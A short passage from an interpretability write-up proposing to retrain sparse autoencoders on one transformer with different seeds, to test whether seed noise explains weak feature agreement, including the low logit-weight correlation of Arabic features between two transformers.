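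Nobody appears to have run this test on transformer A. It would require training several autoencoders with A/1's settings but different seeds, and a second group with different tokens as well. If two runs on A also had a median activation correlation of about 0.72, the difference between A and B would add little. Wang and colleagues' results on Pythia suggest this, since retraining the autoencoders accounted for most of the drop there. But they studied a deeper model, and A/1's resampling of dead units adds another source of randomness.

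Repeating dictionary learning on the same transformer would also test whether interference explains why the Arabic features' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23 between transformers A and B. Two runs on one transformer share the matrices that turn a direction into logit weights. If both runs find nearly the same Arabic direction, their logit weights should also agree on tokens unrelated to Arabic, and the correlation should be much higher.
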